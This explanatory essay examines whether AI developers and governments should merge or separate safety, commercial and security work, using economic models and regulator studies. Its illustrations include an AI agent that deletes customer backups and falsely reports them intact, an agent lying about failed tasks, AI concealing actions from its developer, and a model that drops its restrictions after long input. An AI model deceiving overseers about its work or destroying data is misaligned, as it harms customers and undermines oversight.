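# Integrating safety, commercial and security objectives inside AI developers and governments

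## What integrating safety, commercial and security work means

Organisations that build or oversee a hazardous technology usually employ some people to prevent harm from it, some to sell it or promote its use, and some to guard it against attackers. Integration means giving the safety staff the same head, team, budget or legal mandate as one or both of the other groups. Separation means giving them their own head, budget and route to the final decision-maker, or moving them to another organisation. AI developers and governments both face this choice. OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader in July 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*). The US government's unit for testing advanced AI models, which began as the AI Safety Institute, sits within the Commerce Department. Oil companies, space agencies and financial regulators faced the same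 choice much earlier, and much of the evidence comes from them.

### Safety, security and commercial aims

Safety means preventing unintended harm from a technology. For AI, that includes harm by a system that acts against its developer's intentions. Security means protection against deliberate adversaries such as thieves, hostile states and malicious employees. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) also draw the line at intent in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message m with a checksum, S = CRC(m), which is a short number computed from the message. Bob computes the checksum of the message he receives and compares it with Alice's. If noise has altered the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. However, an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. Alice can protect against this with a code that also depends on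 a secret key k, S = MAC(m, k).

The checksum is a safety tool and the keyed code is a security tool, and people skilled with one may not be skilled with the other. Menon and Vidalis observe that the safety and security professions assess threats with different techniques and apply different criteria for accepting a risk. A manager who combines them in one team still has to manage two disciplines.

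Usage of "safety" and "security" varies. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter, and Jore (2019), in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety*, points out that intention plays a part in safety research too. An AI system that conceals its actions from its developer is hard to classify, because no human attacker is involved but the defences (access limits, monitoring) come largely from security. Under the definition above, it is a safety matter because the developer did not intend the harm.

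Commercial objectives are revenue, market share and meeting the launch dates that customers and investors expect. The equivalent objective for governments is economic growth. Governments also pursue national security, meaning the state's defence and intelligence aims, which can include using AI against others and protecting AI from them.

Safety, commercial and security aims all favour protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the working model. A company that loses its weights gives a rival an expensive product. Security staff count the weights among the company's assets to be defended, and Lin and colleagues classify them the same way. Losing the weights also harms safety work, because the developer cannot monitor, correct or withdraw a copy running on someone else's servers.

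Safety, security and sales staff can also disagree about whether to publish a flaw. Suppose researchers find that a model drops its restrictions after reading a very long document. The safety staff want to warn users, who could trigger the flaw by accident, and let other developers check their own models. The security staff worry that publication would show attackers how to exploit it, and the sales staff worry that customers would cancel contracts. Lin and colleagues note more generally that transparency adopted for safety can expose vulnerabilities. They add that a safety fix may create a new security vulnerability, so safety and security staff can disagree even when neither group cares about revenue.

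Delaying a launch sets safety against revenue, because another month of testing may reveal a fault but will certainly postpone sales. National security can favour either delay or speed, since a defence ministry may want the model tested more thoroughly or may want it in service before a rival state has one.

### Six things an organisation can merge

Safety, commercial and security work within an organisation can share a leader, a team, a budget, information, a legal mandate or the authority to stop a project, and can share any of these without the others.

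Putting teams under a common head is the most visible change, but it may alter little below that level. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulatory agencies, describes the former US Minerals Management Service, which collected taxes on offshore oil and gas and also oversaw the drilling. Under the agency's single head, one associate director ran the tax staff and another ran the offshore staff, and only a few senior officials dealt with both.

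A formally separate body can lose its independence if others control its budget. Many of the scholars in Carrigan and Poole's review regard a regulator's ability to fund itself as a stronger protection than rules against dismissing its leaders, because politicians who vote on an agency's funding keep influence over it. Control of computing time could have the same effect inside an AI developer, where even a safety team with its own vice-president might be unable to run its tests if the product division allocates the chips.

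The organisational chart also does not determine who gets information. Carrigan and Poole mention US agencies that shared responsibility for onshore oil and gas but were unintentionally kept apart by their separate computer systems. Conversely, a developer could house its safety staff in another building but give them every training log.

Legal mandates matter mostly for public bodies. The Canada-Nova Scotia Offshore Petroleum Board, for instance, leases public property to oil companies and regulates the same companies' production, and those duties can compete. Law can also join safety to security. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, covers both subjects in a single chapter for the most advanced models, as the drafting chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This does not by itself bring safety and security staff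 into the same team.

Stop authority is the recognised power to delay or halt a launch, an operation or a training run. A safety team can have its own head, budget and data without having this authority, and a company can grant it to a single engineer inside a product group.

Embedding, which people often confuse with integration, concerns only where safety staff sit and what they work on. The reporting line is the chain of managers who set their priorities, pay and promotion. A specialist can work with the engineers every day while managers outside their team decide her pay and promotion. BP adopted this design after the Deepwater Horizon accident, which killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's *Dudley Sets Up New Safety and Risk Unit* (2010) announced a safety function with expert staff embedded in refineries and exploration projects, a head who reported directly to the chief executive,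 and authority to intervene in all the company's technical activities. BP had also appointed a safety chief after an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005. According to Claims Journal's *BP to Restructure, Create New Safety Unit* (2010), a spokesman said the new role would be stronger because its holder would have representatives in each business unit with the power to intervene.

*How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* proposes the same combination, with experts at the operating sites who answer to senior specialists along an independent line. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, also recommends it in The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*. He says that superiors in the safety line must judge the experts' performance, and that nobody in that line may receive bonuses for production, profit or cost reduction. He told IChemE,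 the magazine's publisher, that BP's version led to a significant improvement in process safety. But Hopkins was assessing a design he advocates, and BP was also splitting up its exploration and production business and reviewing its bonuses and contractors at the time, so the reporting line may not account for all of the improvement.

### Four arrangements and one late defect

A hypothetical developer plans to release an AI agent on a Friday to manage files for businesses. On the Tuesday before, a tester finds that in about one run in fifty, when a disk fills up, the agent deletes the customer's backups and then reports that they are intact. Nobody knows whether the repair will take a day or a month.

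Under a single chain of command, the tester works for a manager who works for the executive in charge of both the product and its safety. The manager and the engineers who can repair the agent hear about the defect on Tuesday. The manager then decides whether to tell the executive. Hopkins's main complaint about industrial companies is that the people who understand a risk answer to fairly junior business managers, and their warnings go no higher. If the news reaches the executive, she weighs the defect against a date she promised and decides what to do. The tester can appeal only to the chief executive, bypassing the people who will set the tester's next bonus. Still, this arrangement is the quickest, because one person can order the repair, reassign the engineers and move the date in a single meeting.

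If the tester sits among the same engineers but reports to a chief safety officer, the engineers still hear from her on Tuesday, and she can tell the safety officer without the product manager's permission. If the safety officer has the authority to stop the launch, he suspends it, and the product executive has to persuade the chief executive to overrule him. Otherwise the product executive decides, and the safety officer has to persuade the chief executive to step in. With three days left, this matters a good deal, because whoever has to appeal has little time to do it. Giving embedded staff a separate reporting line also creates friction. Carrigan and Poole describe a study of the US State Department in which different appraisal systems for different groups of staff caused resentment after a reorganisation.

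A parallel safety office works separately from the engineers, usually on a version of the product that the engineers hand over. If one of the office's testers finds the defect, the office knows on Tuesday and the engineers learn of it from a memo. If a product tester finds it, the office may not hear about it before Friday unless a rule requires the engineers to report it. The head of the office and the product executive then argue their cases to the chief executive, who decides. Whoever loses may be able to appeal to the board.

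Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, calls the weakness of such offices "cold water and an empty gun". He developed the idea after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, when congressional staff asked him how to design a safety office for NASA. The office raises questions that stop production (the cold water), but has little to offer when engineers ask for help solving the problem (the empty gun). Over time, managers sideline it. Woods wants a safety office to be independent, involved in everyday decisions, informed about how the work is really done, and informative to those who can act on what it knows. He admits that these requirements conflict. He proposes funding the office independently of headquarters and making its leaders accountable outside the normal chain of command, but also giving it routine work such as owning technical standards and reviewing whether a project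 is ready. An office doing that routine work might have found the backup problem well before Tuesday.

An outside body, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, learns of the defect if it runs its own tests, if the law compels the developer to report, or if the tester contacts it. Its power ranges from none to a complete veto. The US Fish and Wildlife Service, one of Carrigan and Poole's examples, falls in between. Other federal agencies must consult it before doing anything that might harm an endangered species, and it gives an opinion on whether the action will do so. An AI evaluator on that model would give an opinion on the file agent, and the developer would have to delay the release or go ahead despite the opinion. A licensing regulator could forbid the release, leaving the developer to appeal to a court or a minister. An outside body lets the tester raise the defect with someone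 who does not set her pay, but three days is very little time for outsiders to understand a system they did not build.

A developer can run several of these arrangements at once, with embedded specialists, a review office and an outside evaluator all examining the same agent.

### Two claims about integration

Supporters claim that integration brings earlier influence, better information and less duplication. When Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, announced the company's merger to staff, he argued that safety staff inside research take part in decisions about a model from the start, instead of acting as a final checkpoint before launch, according to The Next Web's summary. Carrigan and Poole report, from research on regulators, that a combined agency can share information across its missions and avoid duplicated tasks and turf wars. If supporters are right, someone at the invented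 developer would have noticed the backup fault while the agent was still being designed.

Opponents claim that integration makes safety give way under pressure. Critics in The Next Web's report think that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. Hopkins (2019) argues in *Organising for Safety* that decentralised structures in general let profit and production take precedence. If safety regularly gives way when it conflicts with another aim, it is subordinate to that aim, even if the written policy promises otherwise and an executive has "safety" in her title.

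Both claims could be true of the same company. An integrated team might catch more defects early and still be overruled on those it finds late. Evidence that safety staff attend more design meetings supports the case for earlier influence, but it does not show whether they would prevail when a deadline is close. Testing that requires examining cases where safety and a deadline conflicted, and seeing which gave way. Formal structure will not explain every result, since Carrigan and Poole find that managers, office locations and professional backgrounds can reinforce or cancel its effects.

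### Measuring safety outcomes

Accidents are a poor measure of integration because serious ones are rare enough that a badly organised company can go years without one. If the invented developer ships on Friday and no customer's disk fills up that month, its accident record stays clean. Accidents also come late. Woods treats a major accident as a sign that a system has been growing brittle for a long time.

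Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, are more common than events that do cause harm, so there are more of them to count. But people have to recognise and record them, so a rising total may mean either that danger has increased or that people are reporting more openly.

Delayed launches are the most direct evidence of whether safety gives way to other objectives, because they can show that someone used their authority to stop a launch. But companies also delay products for reasons unrelated to safety. And a developer that catches defects early has less need to delay, so a record without delays is equally consistent with safety being very well integrated or completely subordinated to other objectives.

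A safety team that publishes findings is evidently looking for problems and allowed to discuss them. The number of findings it publishes depends on what the company releases, and the company sometimes has a good security reason to withhold them. Judging the team by that number could also distort its work. Carrigan and Poole describe how the US workplace safety regulator spent far more of its time on accident hazards than on long-term health risks, because accidents were easier to identify. If managers reward a safety team for each paper, it may likewise choose questions that yield papers.

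Staff reports, whether internal complaints, survey answers or disclosures to outsiders, come closest to showing what actually happened, but people report only when they expect it to be safe and useful. *Culture follows structure*, an article from HSSIB, England's health care safety investigator, treats silence among staff as evidence about the system they work in, not about their character. If safety is judged by the number of complaints, a company whose testers have given up complaining looks safer than one whose managers ignored a tester's complaint.

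## What theory predicts when one body has several goals

Safety work is hard to reward because it is hard to measure. A manager can easily check whether a product launched on the promised date, but has few reliable signs of how carefully the engineers looked for faults. If the company pays a bonus for punctual launches, an engineer responsible for both meeting the date and finding faults gains by looking less carefully. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when such a bonus does more harm than good.

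Their first example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Which side is right depends on how the teacher's tasks interact.

### When two tasks compete for effort

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort among several tasks. The effort benefits the employer but tires the worker and takes time. The employer cannot see the effort, only signals that mix it with random error. It pays the worker a fixed wage plus a commission based on those signals. Because the commission depends partly on luck and the worker dislikes risk, the employer has to pay extra to compensate.

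Suppose the employer can measure task 1 with some error and cannot measure task 2 at all. The best commission on task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how effort on one task affects how tiring further effort on the other is. If C₁₂ is positive, working on one task makes the other more tiring (economists call such tasks substitutes). The subtraction in the numerator then lowers the commission, sometimes to zero or below, even when the employer values task 1 and measures it perfectly. If C₁₂ is negative, working on one task makes the other less tiring, and the employer should pay a higher commission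 on task 1 because it also encourages work on task 2.

Home repairs are an extreme case. A homeowner can easily tell whether a builder finished on time, but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without that care, and that an hour spent on care is as tiring as an hour spent on punctuality. They also assume that the builder will do a certain amount of work for a flat fee, dividing it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the builder's effort away from care, so the best contract has no bonus. This would explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodelling and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that the bonuses may also be rare because homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the deadline anyway.

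A launch bonus for a team that also tests its own product has the same structure as the builder's bonus. The effect would be weaker if the engineers cared about safety or some of the testing sped up their other work.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the interaction between tasks that matters is in C, the worker's own cost. People who favour integration often argue that safety and commercial success go together because customers want safe products, but that is a claim about B, the value of the work to the company. An engineer with one free afternoon still has to choose between finishing a feature and hunting for a rare fault, even if customers want both. Her two tasks do help each other if she builds a test suite that catches both ordinary bugs and unsafe behaviour, because the safety work then shortens her debugging.

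### A worked example

The toy version below is an invented illustration and does not come from Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper. One agent chooses product effort p and safety effort s, at a personal cost of

(p² + s²)/2 + kps.

The agent receives b for each unit of product effort and c for each unit of safety effort. The reward c could be a small bonus, or just the satisfaction of doing the work properly. If k is positive, the two kinds of effort compete, and if k is negative, they help each other. The agent keeps adding effort of each kind until the reward for a little more equals its cost, which gives p + ks = b and s + kp = c. Solving the two equations gives

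s = (c − kb)/(1 − k²) and p = (b − kc)/(1 − k²).

Now fix the safety reward at c = 0.3 and raise the product reward from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Arrangement | Efforts when b = 0.4 | Efforts when b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, competing tasks (k = 0.5) | p = 0.33, s = 0.13 | p = 0.60, s = 0 |
| One agent, tasks that help each other (k = −0.5) | p = 0.73, s = 0.67 | p = 1.00, s = 0.80 |
| Two agents with one task each | p = 0.40, s = 0.30 | p = 0.60, s = 0.30 |

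When the tasks compete, the higher product reward ends safety work, even though nobody has cut the reward for safety or told staff to care less about it. To get safety effort back to 0.3, the company would have to raise the safety reward, c, from 0.3 to 0.525. That may be difficult because it would be paying for work it can barely measure, and staff might start producing whatever the measure counts. The company could instead hold down the product reward. If c is satisfaction rather than pay, the numerator of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula becomes B₁ − kB₂. With k = 0.5, the best product bonus is zero once an extra unit of safety effort is worth twice as much to the company as an extra unit of product effort.

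When the tasks help each other, the single agent does more than twice as much safety work as the specialist, and raising the product reward increases that work further, so separating the jobs would reduce safety work.

The case for a merger therefore depends on k, which can vary with the type of safety work and over time. It is probably negative for much of the work done while a design is still open, when an engineer who understands a hazard can avoid building it in. It is probably positive in the last week before a launch, when every hour of testing leaves one less hour to finish the product. Integration could therefore help a company early in a project and hurt it near the launch.

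The toy model leaves out measurement error, risk aversion, the second salary, and the meetings in which two people explain their work to each other. It counts the separate specialist's 0.3 units of effort as useful even if the engineers ignore everything she finds. It also treats c as fixed, although a manager who takes over a safety team can change what its members earn by doing safety work.

### Who should hold which job

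Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers. They find that each task should belong to only one worker, because basing pay on a noisy measure exposes a worker to risk, and sharing the task would expose both. They also find that one worker should take the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and the other should take those that are hard to measure, with weaker incentives and a lighter load. On this reasoning, a developer should pay its sales staff by results, pay the people who search for rare failures a nearly flat salary, and be wary of declaring safety everyone's job. Hopkins's rule that nobody in the safety line may earn a production bonus is similar advice.

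This argument supports separate jobs but does not by itself require separate departments. A tester on a flat salary can work for the same vice-president as a salesperson on commission. But the vice-president then has two tasks herself. If the board pays her for revenue, the same distortion reappears in her decisions about how many testers to hire and how much computing time they get. Giving safety its own head moves the problem up to the chief executive, who has to pursue both aims under any design.

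Some care cannot be handed to a specialist. For example, an engineer writing code to delete old files decides how careful to be as she types, and a safety department can only inspect the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom make this point about output and quality in factories, and concede that they exaggerate how freely an employer can sort tasks into jobs. Their job-design model also assumes that all tasks compete equally for the worker's attention, so it does not cover cases where safety and product work help each other.

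An employer that cannot measure performance can instead restrict what people do. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why employers impose many rules on salaried clerks but leave salespeople on commission fairly free. A rule that no product ships without a completed test works the same way, because it removes the reward for skipping the test without anyone having to measure the tester's diligence.

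Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from ordinary commerce. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure individual sales. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales. Both facts fit the theory. However, Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two explanations for the electronics result, and neither case shows how people treat a danger that may not appear for years.

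### One investigator or two advocates

Organisations also need people to gather information, which requires different incentives. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to keep, loosen or tighten a model's restrictions. Evidence that the restrictions block legitimate users would favour loosening them, and evidence of misuse would favour tightening them. Hiring one neutral analyst to look for both kinds of evidence seems the obvious choice.

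Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explain why the analyst may not look very hard. They consider investigators whose rewards depend on the final decision, not on the evidence they supply. If the analyst finds strong evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out and the company will probably leave the restrictions alone, as it would if she had found nothing. The decision then doesn't show whether she did thorough work or none, and her reward is the same either way.

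A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. An analyst can search once for evidence on each side of a question. Each search costs her 1 and has a 30% chance of finding decisive evidence for that side. The company changes its policy only if she finds evidence for one side and not the other, and it pays her only if the policy changes. One search gives her a 30% chance of being paid. Two searches give her a 42% chance (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so the second adds only 12 percentage points. To make the second search worthwhile for her, the company must offer a reward of at least 8.33, which means paying her 3.5 on average for work that costs her 2.

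Now suppose the company hires two advocates, one for each side, and pays each only if their side wins. An advocate who searches wins with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, and never wins without searching. A reward of 4.76 is enough to make each of them search, and the average payments add up to 2, the cost of the work. If the chance of finding evidence were 50%, a second search would not change the single analyst's chance of being paid, and above 50% it would reduce it. In either case, no reward tied only to the decision could persuade her to do both searches.

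The single analyst also has a reason to hide evidence. If she finds both pieces, she gets paid only if she conceals one. Advocates will also hide evidence that hurts their own side, but each has an opponent looking for it.

That safeguard depends on the opponents having similar resources. If the advocate for tightening has so little access to the model that her chance of finding evidence falls to 10%, the company will loosen its restrictions 27% of the time and tighten them 7% of the time, even though the same evidence exists as before. A separate safety team without data or computing time would be in the same position, and its failure to report problems would look like a sign that there were none.

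The result also assumes that investigators' rewards depend on the decisions made. A company that could recognise good evidence and pay for it directly would have less trouble with a neutral analyst. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, allows contracts that depend on the information supplied and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones. Either way, somebody other than the advocates has to judge between them. A safety team can act as an advocate when it reports to the same chief executive as the product team, but not if the head of product judges between the two teams' evidence.

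### Neglected goals in public agencies

Government agencies seldom pay bonuses, but legislators can cut their budgets, summon their leaders to hostile hearings and reduce their powers. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to explain why agencies with several legal duties neglect some of them. He expects an agency to fall short on a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency works hard, shares the legislature's goals and has not been captured by industry, because it still has to prove its success with evidence the legislature can understand.

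Biber gives several reasons why an agency might not respond by learning to measure the neglected goal. Some goals, such as the beauty of a landscape, are hard to measure. Others are expensive to measure: one researcher in the mid-1980s estimated that tracking yearly changes in the population of one bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year. Agencies also often cannot match private salaries, so they attract staff through a clear mission, and people who joined for that mission may have little interest in measuring something else. When a legislature adds a new duty to an old agency, the existing staff were trained for the agency's earlier duties.

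Biber's main case is the US Forest Service. Congress told it in 1960 to manage its land for recreation, grazing, watersheds and wildlife as well as timber, and added more explicit environmental duties in 1976. Timber harvests still kept rising through the late 1970s and 1980s. The service judged its field staff partly by timber quotas, recruited mostly foresters, and was slow to gather information about the spotted owl, which depends on old forest. This fits the theory, but there is also a simpler explanation. Members of Congress and the Reagan administration were pressing the service to cut more trees, and part of its budget came from timber sales. Biber acknowledges these pressures and argues that the service's culture also contributed, but we cannot tell from this case how much each mattered.

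Economists and political scientists most often propose splitting the agency as a remedy, but Biber thinks this has limited uses because the conflict can continue between the new agencies. If separate agencies managed logging, mining, grazing and recreation in a forest, they would still want the same land. Someone would have to settle their disputes, and a coordinating agency created to do that would have all the conflicting goals of the original one.

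Moving a goal to another agency can still be worthwhile. When a single agency trades safety against growth, a middle manager may make the choice without it ever reaching a minister. Two agencies that disagree have to take the matter to someone more senior, who then at least knows there is a choice to make. But this can be slow. Biber recounts a study of the Port of Oakland in California, where several agencies, each with its own narrow purpose and a veto, reviewed a plan to dredge the bay. After several years of reports and lawsuits, they had still not settled whether or how to proceed. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that remedies inside a single agency have drawbacks too, since ranking the goals can lead staff to neglect some of them and separating the missions can cause coordination failures.

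Biber also describes arrangements in which one agency keeps the power to decide and another monitors the neglected goal. The monitoring agency may only have a right to comment. A 1986 law required the federal agency that licenses hydroelectric dams to take wildlife agencies' comments more seriously. The licensing agency then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and did so more often where wildlife agencies took part. This is a correlation, and the licensing agency could still ignore the advice. A monitoring agency can do more when it has legal force behind it. The Fish and Wildlife Service's endangered-species reviews constrained the Forest Service most when citizens could sue to enforce the law, as they did over the spotted owl.

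An agency can also hire specialists. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects, and many agencies hired biologists and other scientists to write the studies. Some changed their agencies from within. Others ended up in what Biber calls "organizational cul-de-sacs", improving the details of projects their superiors had already chosen. He concludes that the law worked well for small changes that required little of the agency, poorly for decisions about which projects to pursue, and better when courts or the public applied pressure. Safety specialists who join a product group could similarly have plenty of influence over how a feature works but very little over whether it launches.

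### The case for keeping interdependent work together

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that information reaches the people who need it. Organisation theorists of the 1960s started from the concern that it might not, and their work provides the best case for integration.

James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) classifies work by how people depend on one another. Branches of a bank have pooled interdependence because they share reserves and a reputation but rarely deal with each other, so common rules are enough to coordinate them. A factory that makes parts for an assembly plant has sequential interdependence with it, and the two can work to a schedule. An airline's maintenance and flight operations have reciprocal interdependence, since maintenance supplies usable aircraft and operations sends them back when they need maintenance. Both must keep adjusting to each other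 as new information arrives, which takes more talking and more decisions than following a rule or a schedule. Thompson therefore expects sensible organisations to put reciprocally dependent people in the same small group before grouping anyone else.

Much AI safety work looks reciprocal. A tester finds that an agent lies about failed tasks, the engineers retrain it, its behaviour changes somewhere else, and the tester has to start again. If every round requires a form and a meeting between departments, there will be fewer rounds before launch. Testers in a separate department will also know less about what they are testing, because engineers pass on what they think is relevant, and a hazard that nobody has recognised yet will not seem relevant. On this view, a separate safety office could have excellent incentives and complete independence and still make the product less safe, because it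 would learn too little about the product and learn it too late.

Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, also argues that a combined regulator can sometimes do better than two separate ones, because tasks may need close coordination even when their goals conflict. He opens with the US Federal Reserve, which sets monetary policy and supervises banks. At a 2010 congressional hearing, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, defended the combination. Supporters argued that contact with banks gave the Federal Reserve data it needed for monetary policy and emergency lending. Critics replied that monetary policy distracted it from supervision, and that it might set policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own mistakes. Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a vice-chairman responsible for it. It also moved consumer protection into a new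 bureau, which had its own presidential appointee but was formally housed in the Federal Reserve.

Working on two aims together may also lead people to solutions that a specialist in either one would not look for alone. McCombs School of Business' *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial* reports that efficiency and quality move together more closely when a firm pursues both at once, because its staff discover changes that improve one without harming the other. Pursuing multiple goals is less of a burden for firms whose staff often coordinate face to face than for those that rely on information technology. In the toy model, such a firm would be finding ways to reduce k.

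Thompson's argument also has a gap, because it leaves out incentives. He explains how people should sit and talk if they want to solve a problem together, but a tester and an engineer can share a desk and still have a manager who would rather not hear about the problem. Sitting together makes it easier to pass on a warning, but it doesn't change the reward for acting on it.

Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch tested whether an organisation could have specialists with different outlooks and still get them to cooperate. Their 1967 study, published as the book *Organization and Environment*, covered ten companies: six in plastics, two in packaged foods and two in containers. They interviewed and surveyed managers. They measured specialisation, which they called differentiation, by comparing departments such as research, production and sales on their goals, time horizons, formality of structure and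 the way members dealt with colleagues. To measure integration, meaning the quality of cooperation between departments rather than a common head, they asked managers how well each pair of departments worked together. They then compared both measures with the companies' commercial results, including changes in profits and sales and the share of sales from new products.

In plastics, where products and technology were changing quickly, the two best-performing companies had departments that differed sharply from each other but still cooperated well. Departments with very different outlooks generally found it harder to cooperate. The weaker companies had departments that were less specialised, cooperated less well, or both.

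The successful plastics companies got this result through coordinating staff and teams drawn from several departments, not by putting research and sales under one manager. The coordinators worked best when their outlook lay between those of the departments they connected, when colleagues respected their expertise, and when people argued their disagreements out instead of smoothing them over or letting the more powerful side win. A common boss can make two departments meet, but usually knows less than either about a technical problem and may settle it before anyone has explained it properly. The boss may also pull the departments towards a single outlook, losing the differences that made the specialists useful. For an AI developer, this suggests letting safety staff keep their own standards and time horizons, and giving them daily contact with engineers through people who understand both groups.

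Having a common boss settle conflicts worked better in the container industry, where the technology was stable. The more successful of the two companies there had departments that were more alike, and its senior managers knew enough about a familiar business to settle conflicts themselves. Few people would call advanced AI a familiar business, so the plastics companies are probably the closer comparison.

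The study is small and relies on managers' reports of cooperation. Managers at profitable companies may have remembered their departments as more harmonious than they were. The study measured commercial success and had no separate measure of safety. All the departments in each company ultimately answered to the same top management. So the study supports having separate departments with strong links between them, but provides little evidence on whether safety work should move outside the company.

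### Predictions that evidence could check

If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, safety effort in a merged team should fall when the rewards for launching rise, even if the safety policy stays the same. It should fall most in work that doesn't help anyone ship, such as searching for rare failures in a finished product, and little or not at all in tests that engineers also use for debugging. The change would appear in budgets, staff hours and computing time before it appeared in accidents. The inquiries into accidents at NASA and Boeing are useful partly because investigators could look at schedules and staffing. If a team kept up its late testing while launch bonuses grew, that would be evidence against the theory, or evidence that its staff care enough about safety to resist the bonus.

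Dewatripont and Tirole's theory implies that two opposed teams would bring the decision-maker more evidence than one neutral reviewer, including more cases with strong evidence on both sides. The neutral reviewer would more often report finding nothing. The two teams' advantage would shrink when one team has much less access than the other, or when the organisation rewards people for good evidence whichever way the decision goes.

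If Biber is right, an agency with two goals will neglect the one that is harder to measure, even without pressure from industry or politicians, and will neglect it less once someone finds a way to measure it or outsiders can sue. After the agency is split, disputes should move to ministers' offices, courts and coordinating committees. If they disappeared instead, he would be wrong that a split moves the conflict, unless one of the new agencies had stopped pressing its case.

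Thompson's theory suggests that separating testers from engineers lengthens the time between finding a defect and fixing it, mainly where work passes back and forth many times. The delay should be much smaller for a one-off inspection. Lawrence and Lorsch's evidence suggests that the best safety results should come from organisations that have both distinct safety specialists and strong daily links between them and the engineers. Among organisations with equally strong links, whether the two groups share a boss should make little difference.

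Several of these predictions can hold at once. After a merger, engineers could find ordinary defects months earlier but stop looking for rare ones, and in a simple count of defects the gain would mask the loss. Researchers would need to know when each defect was found, who found it, and how close the launch was at the time.

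## Statistical comparisons of agencies and companies

After a disaster, critics often blame the structure of the organisation that should have prevented it. In 2010 they pointed out that the US regulator of offshore drilling also collected revenue from it, and in 2011 that Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. But people remember the agencies that fail dramatically and overlook others with the same structure. Carrigan raised this problem in his dissertation and tried to avoid it by comparing agencies across the US federal government. Other researchers have compared banks and factories. These studies cover far more organisations than an accident inquiry can, but in most of them the organisations or the politicians overseeing them chose the structure, so whatever led them to choose it may also explain the results.

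### US regulators with a second job

Between 2002 and 2008, the White House Office of Management and Budget rated nearly every federal programme with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Its examiners worked with agency staff to score each programme's purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results score, which made up half the total grade and reflected how far a programme had met its goals. He matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and gave each agency an average score out of 100, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. He classed an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as lending or research.

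| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory programmes only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulatory programmes | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both (mixed regulators) | 38 | 47.9 |

A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's 2017 book gives the gaps as 32% and 17%, but those figures appear to be percentages of the mixed regulators' lower score. The gaps in the table are 24% and 15% of the other groups' scores.

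Mixed regulators might score badly for reasons unrelated to their mix of duties. To account for this, Carrigan controlled for each agency's funding and for how liberal or conservative a panel of experts considered it, and found a gap of 9.5 points. He then compared agencies within the same government department, which removes differences between departments in senior leadership and interest groups. The gap was again 9.5 points, or about a fifth of a typical mixed regulator's score. Based on his standard errors, the plausible range for the first estimate is roughly 2 to 17 points, so we can be fairly confident that mixed regulators scored lower, but not about how much lower. Duties, politics and funding together accounted for only 11% of the variation in agencies' scores.

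The comparison group is also of limited use to lawmakers considering whether to split a mixed regulator. A split would create a pure regulator and something else, so they would want to know how pure regulators perform. Carrigan had only 11 pure regulators, so he pooled them with 95 agencies that do not regulate at all. In the raw averages, pure regulators were 15 points ahead, but with so few of them the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to about 30 points.

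Regulatory programmes in mixed agencies scored 49.0, while the other programmes in those agencies scored 48.2. If combining duties made regulation subordinate, the regulatory programmes should have scored worse. Carrigan takes the result as evidence against the usual account of the disasters, in which the agency neglected regulation for its other job. It also fits poorly with Biber's prediction that an agency will neglect whichever goal is harder to measure. However, an agency that cared little about regulation might set itself easy regulatory goals and meet them, in which case the scores would not reflect the neglect.

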